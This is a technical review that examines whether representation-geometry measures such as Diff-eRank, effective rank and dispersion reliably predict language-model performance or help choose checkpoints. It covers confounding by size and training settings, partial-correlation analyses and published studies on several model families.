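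The definition of Diff-eRank requires models to be compute-optimal, but of the three families, only Cerebras-GPT meets this requirement at every size. OPT-13B comes close, but OPT-125M was trained on 120 times the recommended number of tokens, and even the largest OpenELM model was trained on about 25 times the recommended number. Applied strictly, the definition would also exclude models that developers deliberately train for longer, such as Llama 3 8B, which are often the ones people want to compare.

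Each family has different confounders. In Cerebras-GPT, size and training text increase together, so we can't tell from this family which of them raises Diff-eRank. The OPT models were trained on equal amounts of text, but the larger ones are wider and deeper, and Zhang and colleagues generally trained them with lower learning rates and larger batches. A batch is the text a model processes before each update to its weights. OPT-125M, with batches of 0.5 million tokens, went through about 600,000 updates, while OPT-13B, with batches of 4 million, went through about 75,000. OpenELM has fewer confounders, because Mehta and colleagues used about the same batch size and the same number of updates for every model. But width, depth and learning rate still change with size, and there are only four models.

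### Same size, different amounts of text

None of these families varies the amount of text while holding size fixed, but OPT and Cerebras-GPT together come close. From 1.3B upwards, they have models with the same width and number of layers at each size. Both use GPT-2's tokenizer, and their batch sizes are almost the same up to 6.7B. The Cerebras-GPT models saw less text, but the shortfall shrinks as the models get larger. These are the Diff-eRank values on dolly-15k:

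| Size | OPT tokens | Cerebras-GPT tokens | OPT Diff-eRank | Cerebras-GPT Diff-eRank | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 300 billion | 26 billion | 76.39 | 46.00 | 30.39 |
| 2.7B | 300 billion | 53 billion | 83.02 | 53.90 | 29.12 |
| 6.7B | 300 billion | 133 billion | 89.60 | 67.13 | 22.47 |
| 13B | 300 billion | 257 billion | 89.81 | 77.78 | 12.03 |

The gap in Diff-eRank narrows as the amounts of training text converge. This suggests that Diff-eRank depends on training text as well as model size, which is mildly encouraging because more text also makes models better. OPT leads by 4.8 points at 2.7B and 3.6 points at 6.7B on the seven-task average that Dey and colleagues report. Diff-eRank also ranks OPT first in both pairs, which parameter counts could not have done.

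At 13B, Cerebras-GPT is 1.4 points more accurate, but OPT still has the higher Diff-eRank. Most of that gap of 12 must come from something other than size, width and the amount of text, perhaps the choice of training text or how the developers set the initial weights. Diff-eRank does better than size here, but choosing the model trained on more tokens would have given the same answer in every pair, so the measure adds nothing to the token counts the developers had already published.

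### What width can do by itself

Anything that raises the effective rank of the untrained copy also raises Diff-eRank. Greater width could do this, because random vectors overlap less when they have more entries.

Suppose an untrained model assigned N tokens random vectors in d dimensions that were isotropic, meaning equally likely to point in any direction. The true participation ratio would be d, and the approximation from Chun and colleagues gives an expected value of about

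Nd/(N + d).

With 200 tokens, this value is 159 at a width of 768 (OPT-125M) and 192 at a width of 5,120 (OPT-13B). If training then lowered the value to 100 in both models, the reductions would be 59 and 92. The larger model would seem to have removed far more noise, although both trained models had the same value.

Effective rank, which Diff-eRank uses, is less sensitive to width. For N isotropic token vectors in d dimensions, with N smaller than d, it is about N × e^(−N/(2d)). In this example, it rises from 176 for the narrower model to 196 for the wider one. That 20-point increase is still more than half of the 35-point difference in Diff-eRank between these two OPT models on dolly-15k. The effect depends heavily on text length, and with only 20 tokens, width would make almost no difference.

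This calculation is only an illustration, because the hidden states of untrained transformers are not isotropic. Repeated tokens start from the same vector, and attention mixes earlier tokens into later ones. A simple width effect also fits Cerebras-GPT poorly. Its width rises from 768 to 2,048 between the 111M and 1.3B models. The calculation gives an increase in Diff-eRank of about 15, but the measured increase is only 3.5. Either width matters less in real networks, or the effective rank of the trained models rose as well.

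### Adjusting for size and training

A measure has to predict something about performance that model size does not. It isn't enough for the measure to correlate more strongly with performance than size does, which is what Yadav tried to show for 15 language models.

A partial correlation describes how closely two quantities are related after removing what a third quantity, the control, predicts about each. Researchers predict the measure from the control, predict accuracy from the control, and correlate the two sets of errors. With one control, this gives

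r = (a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²)),

where a is the correlation between measure and accuracy, b is the correlation between measure and size, and c is the correlation between accuracy and size. Suppose b and c are both 0.9. If a is 0.8, the partial correlation is (0.80 − 0.81)/0.19, or about −0.05, so size accounts for the entire relationship. If a is 0.9, the partial correlation is 0.47, which leaves a moderate one. For the Spearman version, researchers replace the values with ranks.

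Added explained variance compares two formulas for predicting performance, one that uses only the controls and one that also uses the measure. If the controls explain 90% of the variation and adding the measure raises this to 93%, the added explained variance is 0.03. Researchers often calculate it on models they didn't use to fit the formulas. An uninformative measure can then score slightly below zero, because fitting it adds error.

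### A controlled test with 108 models

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to 108 small models they had trained themselves, which let them vary choices that are fixed in a released model.

The models follow the design of OLMo, an open model family. They come in six sizes from 4M to 75M parameters, not counting the weights that turn tokens into vectors and back. They all have six layers, and their widths range from 64 to 768. Kulkarni and colleagues trained them on the Pile, a large public collection of text. For each size they began with a default recipe and varied five settings:

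- batch size, from 32 to 512 sequences
- learning rate, which controls how large each update is
- the learning rate at the end of training, from 0 to 10% of its peak
- weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero
- training text, from 8 to 128 billion tokens

The experiments changed one setting at a time, except that batch size increased with the amount of text to avoid extremely long training runs, so the effects of these two settings are partly mixed together. The 18 versions listed for each size include the default recipe five times, so there seem to be only 84 distinct combinations of size and recipe.

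The study measured hidden states at the final layer, using only the last token of each input. Diff-eRank, by contrast, uses every token in a text and takes the difference between the values for the trained and untrained models. The study also measured properties of the unembedding matrix, including isotropy, which compares the directions its vectors favour most and least and equals 1 when they favour none.

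The table shows how each measure correlated with loss on text from the Pile. Lower loss is better, so a negative correlation means that better models tended to have higher values of the measure. Brackets mark correlations that were not statistically significant.

| | Hidden states: effective rank | Hidden states: cosine similarity | Unembedding: effective rank | Unembedding: cosine similarity | Unembedding: isotropy |
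|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.773 | 0.388 | −0.699 | 0.601 | −0.241 |
| Linear adjustment for size and tokens | (−0.008) | (−0.174) | −0.209 | 0.233 | (−0.155) |
| Scaling-law adjustment | 0.729 | 0.337 | −0.724 | 0.635 | −0.333 |
| Partial correlation, all training settings | (−0.122) | (−0.033) | (−0.130) | (−0.170) | −0.280 |
| Added explained variance | 0.009 | −0.001 | −0.003 | 0.001 | 0.029 |

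Without controls, the effective rank of the hidden states has the strongest correlation in the table, at 0.773. With controls for all the training settings, the correlation drops to −0.122, and the measure explains less than 1% of additional variation in loss. The correlation for the effective rank of the unembedding matrix weakens from −0.699 to −0.130, and that measure explains no additional variation. The paper reports this second partial correlation as −0.261 in another table without explaining the difference, but that is also fairly weak.

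Before the controls are applied, better models also had lower effective rank in their hidden states but higher effective rank in their unembedding matrices. Width may explain part of this difference. Kulkarni and colleagues divide the effective rank of the unembedding matrix by its largest possible value. If they did the same for hidden states, a narrow model could score high by using most of its few dimensions.

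Isotropy does best after adjustment for model size and training data, with a partial correlation of −0.280 and an added explained variance of 0.029. With loss measured on computer code instead, its partial correlation weakened to −0.162 and was no longer significant.

Controlling for every training setting is arguably too strict a test for model selection, because someone choosing an open model may not know its weight decay or batch size. If a certain weight decay improved models and raised their effective rank, effective rank would be a useful clue even if its partial correlation was zero. But added explained variance is still tiny when adjusting only for size, computation and the number of tokens, which is closer to what a user might know.

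### The scaling-law figures

One row of the table seems to contradict the others. Kulkarni and colleagues fitted a scaling law to the models, then correlated each measure with the part of the loss that it did not predict. The correlations were still large, at 0.729 for the effective rank of the hidden states and −0.724 for that of the unembedding matrix. They conclude that the measures capture differences in loss that size and training text don't explain.

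However, the linear adjustment, which also removes the effects of size and training text, leaves correlations of only −0.008 and −0.209. The results probably differ because the scaling law fitted these very small models badly and left much of the effect of size in its errors. All five correlations in the scaling-law row are within 0.1 of the values without controls, as one would expect if that adjustment had removed hardly anything. Kulkarni and colleagues don't report whether the errors still correlate with model size, which would be a simple check.

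### Training choices that change the rank

Size is only part of the confounding. Within each of the six sizes, the effective rank of the unembedding matrix still has a correlation of between −0.61 and −0.71 with loss. Training settings must explain most of this, because the partial correlations are much weaker. Kulkarni and colleagues found these patterns:

| Change in training | Effective rank of unembedding matrix | Loss |
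|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | rises | falls, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay | rises | rises in the smallest models, but can fall in larger ones |
| Higher learning rate at the end | rises | rises |
| More text, with larger batches | rises | falls |

Effective rank rises in all four cases, but loss falls consistently only with more text. A high effective rank can therefore come from a lot of training text, which helps the model, or from a learning rate that stayed too high, which harms it. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that small batches lower the rank because common tokens dominate each update and push the matrix's vectors in similar directions. Larger batches average over more text and weaken this effect.

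As a result, models with about the same loss can have very different ranks. Among the 28M models with a loss near 5, the effective rank of the unembedding matrix ranges from 40% to 80% of its maximum. Among the 4M models with a loss near 6.5, it ranges from 10% to 80%. The effective rank of the hidden states varied much less. It hardly changed with batch size and showed no consistent trend with the amount of text, even though more text was the only change that reliably made models better.

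Design choices also affect these measures. Some developers tie the unembedding matrix, meaning they also use it to turn tokens into vectors. In the 4M model, tying raised effective rank from 49% to 56% but worsened loss slightly, from 6.68 to 6.78. In the 75M model, it raised effective rank from 85% to 88% and improved loss slightly, from 4.62 to 4.59. Mehta and colleagues used tying in OpenELM, so any difference between its unembedding matrix and that of an untied family would partly reflect this choice.

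### Does low rank make small models worse?

The idea that a low-rank unembedding matrix harms performance comes largely from the Pythia models, which were all trained on about 300 billion tokens. The smallest ones get worse late in training, which researchers call saturation. *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) found that the final version of Pythia-160M answered 73.4% of the questions in a science benchmark correctly, down from 79.6% for the best earlier version.

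Godey and colleagues attribute saturation to the softmax bottleneck. An unembedding matrix can't have a rank above the width of the hidden state, however large the vocabulary is. If the true next-token probabilities vary in more directions than that, the model can't reproduce them in every context. To find out when this matters, they trained new unembedding matrices of limited rank for several pretrained models, keeping the other weights fixed. Predictions became noticeably worse when the rank was below about 1,000, regardless of model size. Many small models have hidden states narrower than this. In the small Pythia models, the spectrum of the unembedding matrix first became flatter and then suddenly concentrated in a few directions, at roughly the point in training when performance dropped.

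Kulkarni and colleagues tested this explanation by training a 14M OLMo-style model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M. The designs differed only in that the OLMo model ran its attention and feed-forward steps one after the other, while Pythia runs them in parallel. Pythia-14M's loss rose late in training as its effective rank fell sharply, but the OLMo model showed neither change. When they trained another 14M OLMo model on 8 billion tokens with small batches, its effective rank fell much lower, but its loss did not rise.

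The paper concludes that low effective rank is neither necessary nor sufficient to explain saturation. The last model supports the claim that it isn't sufficient, but its training may have stopped too early for it to saturate. It was trained on 8 billion tokens, about 570 per parameter, while Pythia-14M was trained on more than 21,000 per parameter. Showing that low rank isn't necessary would require a model that saturates while its rank stays high, and the paper doesn't present one. The comparison does show that heavy overtraining doesn't always cause saturation in a small model. A sudden fall in rank may still be a useful warning, since the fall was abrupt in Pythia-14M and gradual in the OLMo model.

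### Predicting what loss misses

Since users can compute loss directly, Kulkarni and colleagues also tested whether the measures predict several outcomes that loss on ordinary text might miss.

The effective rank of the hidden states had a correlation of 0.831 with loss on computer code, but this fell to 0.117 after controlling for model size and training data. Adding effective rank to those controls changed the explained variance by −0.009. Loss on the Pile predicted loss on code much better, and the relationship between the two losses was almost linear.

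Loss on the Pile was a weaker predictor of how well models did after fine-tuning on Python code or mathematical web pages. The effective rank of the hidden states added 0.071 to the explained variance for Python, the largest gain in the study, and 0.030 for mathematics. Kulkarni and colleagues say that the effect doesn't carry over to mathematics, although a significant partial correlation of −0.308 suggests that a weaker effect might. The result is hard to use because the direction of the relationship depends on the controls. For mathematics, higher rank went with worse models before the controls were applied (a correlation of 0.905) and with better models afterwards.

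The most promising use of these measures is predicting damage from quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory. Across the 4M models, loss after quantisation rose almost steadily as the effective rank of the unembedding matrix fell. Quantisation severely damaged the models trained with low weight decay. Beforehand, their rank was extremely low but their loss was good, so loss alone would not have predicted the damage.

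This pattern was less regular in the 28M models and inconsistent in the 75M models. Across all sizes, the partial correlation with loss after quantisation was −0.210 on the Pile and −0.223 on code. Both are statistically significant, but explained variance rose by only 0.006 and 0.018. One sentence in the paper's appendix describes the least damaged models as having lower effective rank, which conflicts with the main text and with the signs of these correlations. Someone planning to quantise a model can also measure its loss directly afterwards.

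### Do the results apply to larger models?

The largest model in the study has 75M parameters and a width of 768, the same as OPT-125M. Training settings changed effective rank less in the larger models, so the confounding might be weaker at the sizes people use. Kulkarni and colleagues report these partial correlations between the effective rank of the unembedding matrix and loss at each size:

| Size | 4M | 8M | 16M | 28M | 40M | 75M |
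|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation | 0.024 | −0.046 | −0.244 | −0.225 | −0.256 | −0.483 |

Only the value for the 75M models is statistically significant. With six tests, at least one would be significant about 26% of the time even if there were no relationship, and each value is based on only 18 models, with four or five controls. Still, the correlations generally get stronger as model size increases. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest this is because they used overly large batches more often for the small models than for the larger ones, which kept rank high but made performance worse. If the trend continued, effective rank could be a better guide to models with billions of parameters than this study suggests.

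Their main outcome was loss, and they did not test whether the measures predict benchmark accuracy. This is understandable, since models this small would probably do little better than guessing on many benchmarks. They also looked only at the final layer. Because they changed the training recipes rather than the rank itself, the results can't show the effect of raising the rank alone.

A similar study with billion-parameter models could address most of these limits, but it would require a lot of compute. Training the 108 small models took about 3,000 GPU hours, and the compute needed for each run grows with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens.

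## Can the measures pick the best checkpoint or fine-tuned version of one model?

Checkpoints are copies of a model saved during training. Those from one run share a size, an architecture and a tokenizer, as do most fine-tuned versions of one base model, which removes many of the differences that distort comparisons between model families. Diff-eRank also becomes simpler within a run. It subtracts the trained model's effective rank from that of the untrained network, which is the same for every checkpoint, so the checkpoint with the highest Diff-eRank is the one with the lowest effective rank.

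Picking the best version of one model is still hard because the candidates tend to perform more similarly than different models do. Loss per token is also comparable across versions, which makes it a stronger alternative to representation measures. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, evaluated the checkpoints of 75 fine-tuning runs and found a median gap of 3.5 percentage points between a run's best and worst checkpoint. Fine-tuned versions can also differ in training settings, which strongly affected effective rank in the 108 small models that Kulkarni and colleagues studied. They advise comparing geometric measures only between models with matched settings.

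### Dispersion across texts

The most detailed case for using a measure this way comes from Li and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. For N texts with hidden states E₁ to E_N, their measure, representation dispersion, is the average pairwise cosine distance:

D = 2/(N(N − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(Eᵢ, Eⱼ)),

where the sum covers every pair once. For example, three hidden states that point at 0°, 60° and 90° in a plane have pairwise distances of 0.5, 1 and 0.13, so D is about 0.54.

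To compare dispersion with perplexity, the researchers measured the perplexity of 100,000 passages of 512 tokens each and grouped passages with similar perplexity into bins. They then computed the dispersion of the last layer's hidden states within bins from across the perplexity range. They tested ten models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, news and medical papers. Hidden states were consistently more dispersed for passages that a model predicted well than for passages it predicted badly. In Llama-3.2-1B, which they examined more closely, the relationship was strongest in the deeper layers and unclear in the early ones.

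This experiment compares different texts in one model, whereas choosing a checkpoint means comparing different models on the same texts. The relationship it finds across texts doesn't imply the same relationship across models, and may partly come from the texts themselves. For instance, tables of sports results might be hard to predict and also resemble each other.

A second experiment has the same limitation. Li and colleagues sorted benchmark questions by whether a model had answered them correctly, then drew sets of 100 questions with between 0% and 100% correct answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, dispersion rose from 0.080 when all the answers were wrong to 0.140 when all were right. Perplexity on the same questions barely changed, and was slightly worse for the questions the model got right (4.53 against 4.42). Dispersion therefore tracked correct answers better than perplexity did, though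 perplexity on a question's wording is a weak indicator of whether a model knows the answer.

The published tables also allow a comparison between models. Each cell gives the dispersion when all the answers are wrong, followed by the dispersion when all are right:

| Questions | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.043 to 0.058 | 0.092 to 0.153 | 0.080 to 0.140 |
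| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.040 to 0.061 | 0.090 to 0.144 | 0.079 to 0.118 |
| HellaSwag (finishing a story) | 0.030 to 0.035 | 0.051 to 0.071 | 0.051 to 0.075 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.708 to 0.729 | 0.716 to 0.727 | 0.693 to 0.711 |
| QuAIL (reading) | 0.188 to 0.194 | 0.101 to 0.126 | 0.066 to 0.089 |

Dispersion is higher for correct answers in every cell of the table, but it doesn't rank the three models. On MMLU, dispersion is higher for the 3B model with 60% of its answers right (0.136) than for the 8B model with 80% right (0.134). On QuAIL, the 1B model's hidden states are more dispersed when every answer is wrong than the 8B model's are when every answer is right. The models differ in size, so the table doesn't rule out a better result for checkpoints of a single model. But it does show that a measure that works for comparing texts may not work for comparing models.

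Li and colleagues also used dispersion to estimate accuracy on MMLU. They fitted a curve to 20% of the questions with known answers, chose the type of curve on another 10%, and predicted accuracy on the rest. The average error was between 1.4 and 2.2 percentage points, depending on the model. But 20% of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions is about 2,800, and a model's accuracy on those would usually be within about 1 point of its accuracy on the others.

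### The dispersion gap

For choosing between versions of a model, Li and colleagues propose a different measure, which uses no hidden states, only the token vectors in the unembedding matrix. The user picks a set T of tokens that matter for the task, such as the digits for mathematics, and a set R of everyday tokens. The dispersion gap is

G = (average distance within T) + (average distance between T and R).

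A large gap means that the digits' vectors are far from each other and from those of ordinary words. Computing the gap only requires reading the matrix from the downloaded file, so it needs no text or graphics processor.

Li and colleagues report that the gap perfectly ranks nine Qwen checkpoints by accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, with a rank correlation above 0.95. Their appendix lists only eight models. Adding up the published distances gives these gaps:

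| Model | Accuracy on MATH (%) | Gap (Euclidean) | Gap (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.0 | 2.13 | 1.26 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 49.8 | 2.59 | 1.41 |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.9 | 2.64 | 1.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 1.43 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.4 | 2.09 | 1.32 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.8 | 2.15 | 1.34 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.6 | 2.15 | 1.22 |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | 93.9 | 2.21 | 1.25 |

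Over all eight models, the rank correlation between gap and accuracy is only 0.43 with Euclidean distances and 0.14 with cosine distances. Within each size, however, ranking the models by gap gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with both kinds of distance. Choosing a fine-tuned version depends on comparisons within one size, and Li and colleagues recommend using the gap for this purpose.

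Model size therefore doesn't explain why the gap works in this data. If anything, differences in size make it less reliable. Qwen2.5-7B has the smallest gap of all eight models, although it is almost 15 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The amount of mathematical training is a more plausible explanation. The Math models had extra training in mathematics, and the Distill models were trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) notes that the 1.5B Distill model started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so it had both kinds of training. The gap might be useful for detecting such training in an unlabelled checkpoint, but here the models' names already show it. The eight models are also not eight independent tests, because the same few training recipes are repeated at each size.

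The size of the Euclidean gap is a poor guide to how much better one version is. From Qwen2.5-7B to the Math version, the gap grows by 0.66 and accuracy rises by 5.6 points. From the Math version to the Distill version, the gap grows by only 0.05, but accuracy rises by 37.4 points. A user who saw only the 0.05 increase would probably treat the Math and Distill versions as equal.

### Does the list of tokens matter?

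If the gap detects mathematical training, that training should spread digits out more than other tokens. With Euclidean distances, it usually does. From Qwen2.5-1.5B to its Math version, for example, the average distance grows by 27% between digits and by 17% between everyday tokens. The exception is Qwen2.5-7B, where the two distances grow by 53% and 55%, which could happen if training made all the vectors longer. Cosine distance ignores length, and for this model it rises from 0.179 to 0.267 between digits but falls slightly between everyday tokens, from 0.936 to 0.926.

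The results for code are less reassuring. Li and colleagues compared Llama 2 with CodeLlama, a version with further training on code, using programming keywords as the task tokens:

| Model | HumanEval score (%) | Gap (Euclidean) | Everyday tokens only (Euclidean) | Gap (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 12.2 | 2.94 | 1.37 | 1.926 |
| Llama 2-13B | 20.1 | 4.16 | 1.90 | 1.880 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 33.5 | 4.70 | 2.34 | 1.909 |
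| CodeLlama-13B | 36.0 | 5.11 | 2.53 | 1.902 |

The Euclidean gap ranks all four models correctly, but so does the distance between everyday tokens, with no programming keywords included. The cosine gap is highest for the weakest model, and its rank correlation with the score is −0.4. It fails even between models of the same size, ranking Llama 2 above CodeLlama at 7B. The definition allows either distance, and a user with no scores to check could not tell which to trust. Repeating both tests with unrelated tokens, such as first names, would show how much the choice of tokens contributes.

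Li and colleagues describe the gap as a coarse filter that flags versions with too little training in the relevant field, leaving the user to test the rest properly. The results within each size fit that description much better than the claim of a perfect ranking.

Statistics based on the spectrum of the other weights seem less useful for choosing between versions of a model. Qi and colleagues studied 12 sequences of post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant or reasoning model. They listed the singular values of each attention and feed-forward matrix before and after each stage, and found that the cosine similarity between the two lists was always above 0.9999. So a statistic that depends only on the shape of the spectrum would hardly change, even though the models' behaviour often changed greatly.

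### Thirty checkpoints of OLMo-7B

Li and colleagues also ran a larger test on 30 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, taken every 20,000 training steps from step 120,000 to step 700,000. The dispersion gap had a rank correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on GSM8K, which contains school math problems, and 0.95 with the score on HumanEval. The checkpoints all have the same size and tokenizer, so differences in those can't explain the correlations, and with 30 checkpoints the correlations are far too strong to be chance.

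But accuracy and the gap both mostly rise during training, and any other quantity that rises steadily, such as the number of training steps, would also correlate with accuracy. Suppose accuracy rises over the first eight of ten checkpoints, then falls at each of the last two while staying above the seventh. A measure that rises at every checkpoint would have a rank correlation of 0.95 with accuracy, yet selecting the checkpoint with the highest value would give the tenth, which is less accurate than the eighth and ninth.

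A more informative test would remove the upward trend from both the gap and accuracy, then check whether their remaining ups and downs match. The strong correlations don't show whether they do. Li and colleagues also left out the first 120,000 steps, which they call a burn-in phase. That is reasonable for choosing among late checkpoints, but the correlations then don't cover the period when geometry may change most.

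### Raising dispersion during training

Li and colleagues tried to find out whether dispersion improves prediction by adding it to the quantity that training minimises:

training loss = usual loss − λ × dispersion.

The weight λ sets how strongly training rewards dispersion. They trained GPT-2 small, a model with about 117 million parameters, from scratch on Wikipedia text. In a separate experiment they reversed the sign, so that training penalised dispersion. The table gives perplexity after 1,000 steps:

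| Learning rate | Usual loss | Dispersion rewarded | Dispersion penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 111.3 | 108.2 | 137.0 |
| 0.0007 | 96.7 | 93.6 | 124.2 |
| 0.0005 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 101.7 |

Rewarding dispersion helped slightly, and penalising it hurt by a much larger amount. The benefit was larger when training used a mixture of Wikipedia and Python code and rewarded only the distance between the two. Perplexity then fell by 7% to 15% on Wikipedia and by 6% to 9% on code.

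The comparison favours dispersion in two ways. For the reward, the researchers tried 11 values of λ at each learning rate and kept the best on validation text, but they tried only one weight for the penalty, 0.1. That weight is at least five times as large as the reward weights selected for the mixed text, and any extra objective can harm training if it is weighted heavily. The runs were also very short. At 64 passages of 512 tokens per step, 1,000 steps cover about 33 million tokens, or 0.3 tokens per parameter, so the gain might disappear in a training run of normal length.

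The dispersion paper says its penalty experiment reinforces a causal link, but its limitations section says it can't definitively establish causality. It also warns that average cosine distance may miss important features of the geometry, and that most of the texts it used were in standard English. Even proof that dispersion affects performance wouldn't make it a good way to rank checkpoints, because many other things affect both.

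### The direction changes during pre-training

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked effective rank and the spectrum's slope α through whole training runs of OLMo-2 (1 and 7 billion parameters) and Pythia (160 million to 12 billion). At each checkpoint, they computed both measures from the last layer's hidden states for the final tokens of 15,000 web texts.

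Loss fell almost steadily, but Li, Agrawal and colleagues found that effective rank went through three phases. It dropped sharply in the initial "warmup" phase, while the learning rate was still rising, and the models wrote repetitive text. It then grew two- to threefold in the "entropy-seeking" phase, and fell again in the "compression-seeking" phase as the variance became more concentrated in the leading directions. The same sequence appeared in both families and at different layers.

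Different abilities improved at different times. During the expansion, Pythia's predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short phrases in its training data, and the match was closest near the end of that phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose mostly during the later compression. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose throughout both phases.

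The same phases appeared in a simple linear model with a few classes in place of tokens. Training first separated the common classes and spread out the vectors. The rare classes then had to share the directions already in use, which concentrated the variance. This compression disappeared when all classes were equally common, or when the vectors had about as many dimensions as there were classes. Real language models have a skewed vocabulary and far fewer dimensions than tokens, so compression is plausible for them too, but the toy model can't predict when compression will begin.

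This is a serious problem for choosing checkpoints. Across the checkpoints of each of five Pythia models, SciQ accuracy had a correlation of between −0.64 and −0.89 with effective rank. For OLMo-2-1B it was −0.62. These correlations suggest choosing the checkpoint with the lowest effective rank, but that rule can go badly wrong. Consider six invented checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
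|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 400 | 100 | 300 | 250 | 200 | 150 |
| Accuracy (%) | 25 | 30 | 45 | 55 | 65 | 75 |

The rank correlation is −0.43, but choosing the checkpoint with the lowest effective rank would select checkpoint 2, just after the initial collapse. Choosing the highest would be even worse, since it would select checkpoint 1. Using the measure would require measuring a series of checkpoints to learn which phase each one is in. Even that may not be enough, because OLMo-2-7B showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training.

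A model can also keep using the weaker directions after its representations compress. When Li, Agrawal and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions of the hidden states, Pythia-1B's accuracy on SciQ fell from 83.8% to 22.5%, slightly below guessing. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 84.9%.

### Post-training changes it again

The same study followed Tülu 3.1, an open model built from Llama-3.1-8B in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example instructions and responses, steadily raised effective rank. So did preference tuning, which trains it to favour the better of two responses. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, steadily lowered effective rank.

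All three stages are meant to improve the model, but a rule that prefers high effective rank would favour later checkpoints in the first two stages and earlier ones in the third. A rule that prefers low effective rank would do the reverse. In the small test on OPT-1.3B, further training on Wikipedia lowered effective rank slightly as accuracy rose. Because the direction differs between stages, that result can't show whether lower effective rank indicates a better model after other kinds of training.

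Sometimes no single version is best, because the ranking depends on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. Li, Agrawal and colleagues tested Tülu on competition mathematics and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was right. The version after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning did better than an earlier version with 16 attempts, but worse with 256. They suggest that higher effective rank helps a model explore more solutions, but this comparison shows only a correlation.

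The best checkpoint can also depend on the next stage of training. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to different supervised fine-tuning checkpoints of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. The checkpoint with the best score beforehand was the worst starting point. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the checkpoints ranked in the same order before and after reinforcement learning.

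*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) tested another kind of hidden-state measure, StALT, which tracks how hidden states change as the model works. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on worked solutions to mathematics problems slightly raised its accuracy on those same problems, while StALT fell steadily. Memorisation may explain the improvement, since the model had seen the solutions. If so, the fall in StALT could be a useful warning, even though it makes StALT a poor predictor of the score.

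### Can a measure beat keeping the last checkpoint?

Since higher values are better in some cases and lower values in others, watching for a turning point within one run might work better than looking for a high or low value. *Less is More* (2025) reports that in a text classification task, the local intrinsic dimension of the hidden states first fell, then rose as the model began to overfit. A developer could in principle stop training at the lowest point, without needing labels to find it.

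*FinRegimeBench* (2026) tested a similar rule on five models of financial time series. The rule chose the first checkpoint whose effective rank had fallen more than 1% below its highest value so far, and it gave no consistent improvement over keeping the last checkpoint. All five models got at least slightly worse at grouping market conditions, even though their effective rank didn't fall substantially. These aren't language models, but the last checkpoint is the right comparison because choosing it takes no extra work.

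Keeping the last checkpoint is hard to beat for language models too. In the 75 fine-tuning runs, Chang and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was 0.76 points less accurate than the last one. They also tried a method that needs no labels, in which every checkpoint answers the same questions and the one that most often gives the most common answer is chosen. In 60 runs on mathematics, this method beat selection by loss by 0.85 points, but it beat the last checkpoint by only 0.15 points (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.37). A measure that selects fine-tuning checkpoints better than loss does may therefore still be no better than keeping the last one.

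Geometry may be more useful combined with loss than alone. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) trained small models of three sizes with six methods, five of which save memory by restricting weights or updates. Using 90 checkpoints, they predicted average performance on 11 tasks, each time fitting on two model sizes and testing on the third. Predictions from validation loss alone had a correlation of 0.873 with actual performance, compared with 0.498 for eight geometric statistics and 0.913 for all nine measures together. The gain from adding geometry is probably somewhat overstated, because they chose the eight statistics for correlating with performance in the same direction at all three sizes, including the test size.

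## Can the number change while the model behaves the same?

A difference in effective rank or dispersion doesn't always reflect a difference between the models being compared. Anyone who has a model's weights can rewrite them to change its effective rank without changing any prediction. The result can also depend mostly on a few unusually large entries in the hidden states, or on the choice of text.

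### Same predictions, different effective rank

A model's last step multiplies the hidden state h by the unembedding matrix W to get a score for each token. Take any matrix A that has an inverse, replace h with Ah, and replace W with WA⁻¹. The scores stay the same, because

(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh.

The next-token probabilities therefore stay the same too, as do the loss, benchmark accuracy and generated text. But the covariance matrix of the hidden states changes from C to ACAᵀ, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped.

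For example, suppose four tokens have the hidden states (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both axes have a variance of 1, so the effective rank is 2. If we multiply the first entry of every hidden state by 10 and divide the matching unembedding weights by 10, every vocabulary token's score stays the same. A token with weights (3, 1) scored 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4 for the first hidden state, and it now scores 0.3 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 4. But the variances are now 100 and 1, so their shares of the total are 0.990 and 0.010, the entropy is 0.056 and the effective rank is about 1.06.

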